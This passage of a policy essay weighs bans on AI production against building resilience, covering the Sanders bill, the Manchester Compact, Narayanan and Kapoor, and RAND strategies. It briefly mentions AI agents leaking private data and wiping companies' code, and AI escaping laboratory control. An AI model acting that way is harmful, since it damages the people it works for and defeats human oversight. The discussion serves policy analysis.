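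The most awkward part of the Act is its list of six "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research, so by their own account the Act would outlaw models that companies already sell. Some supporters may want that, but it is a much larger step than banning a future superintelligence. The ban on possession could also cover people who have downloaded a capable open-weight model, and the police could hardly enforce it without searching private computers.

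The Act remains in committee. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump could still veto it. Casar has suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), and thinks some Republicans might support it. This bill would be narrower but hard to enforce, because developers already use AI agents for many research tasks, and an inspector inside the company would have to judge when people had stopped directing the work.

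Sanders had earlier proposed a milder limit in the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). Inspectors could check a building ban from the air, but existing data centres would keep running and developers could build new ones abroad. Local voters seem fairly receptive to such restrictions. Of roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres in November, about 33 restrictive ones passed. However, Landes notes that most voters worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

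An American pause would also need other countries to follow, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. The Act would direct the government to pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement that would be easier to sign. Britain leads the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham hopes its leaders will agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November of that year. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles:

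- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of these limits the number of chips a country may make or the size of a training run. The Compact would therefore place a fairly small burden on the leading developers, but it would delay them very little. Its value would depend on what the independent experts could see and whether they could stop a release. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

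UK AISI has given Burnham reasons to want more than this. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute says that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be enough for much stronger systems. If so, an inspector could do everything the Compact asks and still not know whether a new model was safe. The institute also says it is highly uncertain whether AI will outpace human control.

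The timetable is also a problem, as Burnham acknowledges. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about five times as large by the summit. Washington may not sign anyway. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The American counterpart of UK AISI has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's, so it would also struggle to carry out many inspections.

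### The case for resilience

The best-known case against limiting production is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think the danger of an AI escaping control and causing a catastrophe is speculative, and worry more about people who use AI for terrorism, fraud or political power.

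Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for any policy that tries to limit how many people have powerful AI, including export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They think it will fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. A government that persisted would have to monitor more and more computers. Krueger sees the same danger in acting slowly, but concludes that governments should remove the chips soon, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't attempt nonproliferation.

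They also argue that nonproliferation makes failures worse. If a few companies supply every model, a flaw in one model can affect every product built on that model, just as worms spread through computers that all ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers can study the models for safety problems. And if everyone relies on keeping a model secret, one leak leaves everyone unprepared.

Their alternative is resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Much of this work happens outside AI companies. A terrorist who gets a pathogen design from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders. Software companies can pay people who report flaws, and hospitals can hire experts to attack their systems and show them what to fix. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI.

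The historical evidence for defending against misuse is fairly good in computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan note in the follow-up essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that automatic tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders gained at least as much as attackers because they knew their own systems better. But there was a bad period first, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. AI could bring another such period, and the poorly defended targets now include power grids.

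Slow adoption doesn't offer much protection against attackers, as the follow-up essay concedes. A bank may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal gang can use a new model the day it is released. The argument for resilience therefore depends on how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities that attackers find.

Resilience is cheap compared with dismantling an industry. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The total is about £10 per person. Resilience is also easier to check than compliance with a treaty, because a government can test its own hospitals without anyone else's permission. A proposed British law would require companies that run essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, which would show whether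 the defences were working. But no test can show that they will hold against future models.

Putting resilience into practice is the harder problem. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that American officials favour restrictions on AI companies because the president can impose them alone, while resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among hundreds of agencies and companies. This admission weakens their case. If the US government is too disorganised to defend its hospitals, a policy that relies on it to do so could fail as badly as the policies they criticise.

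### Riding out advanced AI and its accidents

RAND has published two strategies that apply similar thinking to competition between states. "AGI Rideout", by Frelinger and Mueller, is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It addresses the fear that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, will permanently dominate everyone else. A government that expects to survive its rival's success can wait instead of racing or attacking.

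Under the plan, the United States would aim to avoid disaster however quickly AGI arrives and to keep as many choices open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This needs no agreement with China, so no one has to inspect Chinese data centres, and the government can rehearse the loss of its own sites. But the government has to pay for spare capacity and for defences against weapons that it can't yet describe. The plan also depends on defence being possible. If a rival's AI could disable American forces within days, resilience would not give the government time to respond. And because the plan is designed to withstand a hostile state, it does little about an AI that escapes from an American laboratory.

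Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, is concerned about accidents and borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated, tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody can foresee. AI agents make such systems faster and less predictable. Agents have leaked private data and wiped companies' code, and a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte found that only one in five companies using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

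Jackson argues that countries should therefore compete on AI's benefits minus the damage it does. Suppose one country starts using advanced AI a year before another, and each gains 100 a year from it. If accidents and misuse cost the first country 40 a year and the second 20, their net gains are 60 and 80 a year. Three years after the first country starts, it is still ahead, by 180 to 160. After four years they are level at 240, and from then on the more careful country leads.

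This gives companies and governments a selfish reason to invest in safety, which a treaty can't easily do. They can also check their progress by adding up what incidents cost them. But the calculation assumes that the second country gets the chance to catch up. A country that used its one-year lead to disarm its rivals would not have to keep competing. Jackson addresses futures between great abundance and catastrophe, where the argument is much more useful than at either extreme.

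### Where each side is weakest

Limits on production leave existing models in place. Krueger's chip buyback would also take AI away from law-abiding defenders first, because a hospital would hand in its chips or lose its cloud service, while a gang would hide the 16 chips it needs. Any country that limits production therefore still needs to defend itself against existing models, probably for decades.

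Defenders, however, have to cope with every later and stronger model. Suppose a new generation of AI appears every six months and defences have a 95 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe with each one. Over five years they must succeed ten times in a row, and the chance of that is 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). With a 99 percent chance each time, it rises to 90 percent. This calculation treats the generations as independent. In practice, defenders learn and can use the new models themselves, but stronger models may also create kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for. The journalist Derek Thompson makes a similar argument that AI's new abilities surprise even the companies that build it, so the government may have to keep some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan quote his argument and reject it.

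The same arithmetic applies to a ban, which has to hold every year against every country and company that might cheat. But a single failure of a ban leads to one dangerous project that others may still have time to discover, whereas a single failure of defences against an engineered pandemic kills many people. Defence is the better choice against fraud or ordinary hacking, because societies can absorb many small failures and a worldwide ban would be far out of proportion to the harm it prevented.

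Both sides understate how much the choice between these strategies depends on the pace of AI progress. If advanced AI takes decades to arrive, governments have time to strengthen the defenses of hospitals and power grids, and a treaty would impose a large burden for a small gain. If AI can soon do most AI research, the next model may be in use before defenses against the last one are finished. Faster model development at Anthropic and OpenAI is some evidence for the second scenario, but it doesn't show how much harm people will manage to do with the models.

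### Using limits to buy time for defence

Many people in this debate accept parts of both programmes. Kapoor and Narayanan call American chip controls a "modest" intervention on which reasonable people can differ, and think that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They object to treating the delay as a solution, because they think the gap between the best models and those anyone can get is a few months at most. Most measurements of open-weight models suggest a slightly longer gap, but the difference is too small to affect their argument. They also underrate chip controls against a rival state, because a chip shortage limits how many copies of a model that state can run, and this limit lasts much longer than a few months.

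Britain is following both courses. Along with the Compact, Burnham's government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. The plan is urgent because a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline in late November. Burnham says the attackers used AI tools, and that Britain's cyber security agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise may come from better reporting.

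Some developers favour a slower pace without a ban. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed audits, independent testing and measures to manage the speed of frontier development in a November essay. OpenAI has described gradually raising the permitted level of AI capability as safety techniques improve. Rules that smaller competitors can't afford to meet would benefit both companies and concentrate power in the way Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. The proposals may still be sound, but the companies' interest in them is a reason to let someone other than the leading developers set the pace.

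A delay helps only if people use it to make repairs. A few months is too short for many hospitals to replace old equipment, but they could use the time to disconnect their oldest machines from the internet. A government that restricts chips or models to gain time should first find out which essential services will take longest to repair, and pay for that work before the restriction starts to lose its effect.

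The two programmes are hardest to combine when it comes to open-weight models. Publishing a model lets small companies and poor countries use it for defence without a large developer's permission, but the model cannot be withdrawn later. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this conflict and would cautiously promote open models for now, while preparing to change policy if AI doesn't develop as they expect. A new policy would apply only to later models. Testing a model before its release and giving defenders access a few months early would keep more options open, with a modest disadvantage for everyone who has to wait.
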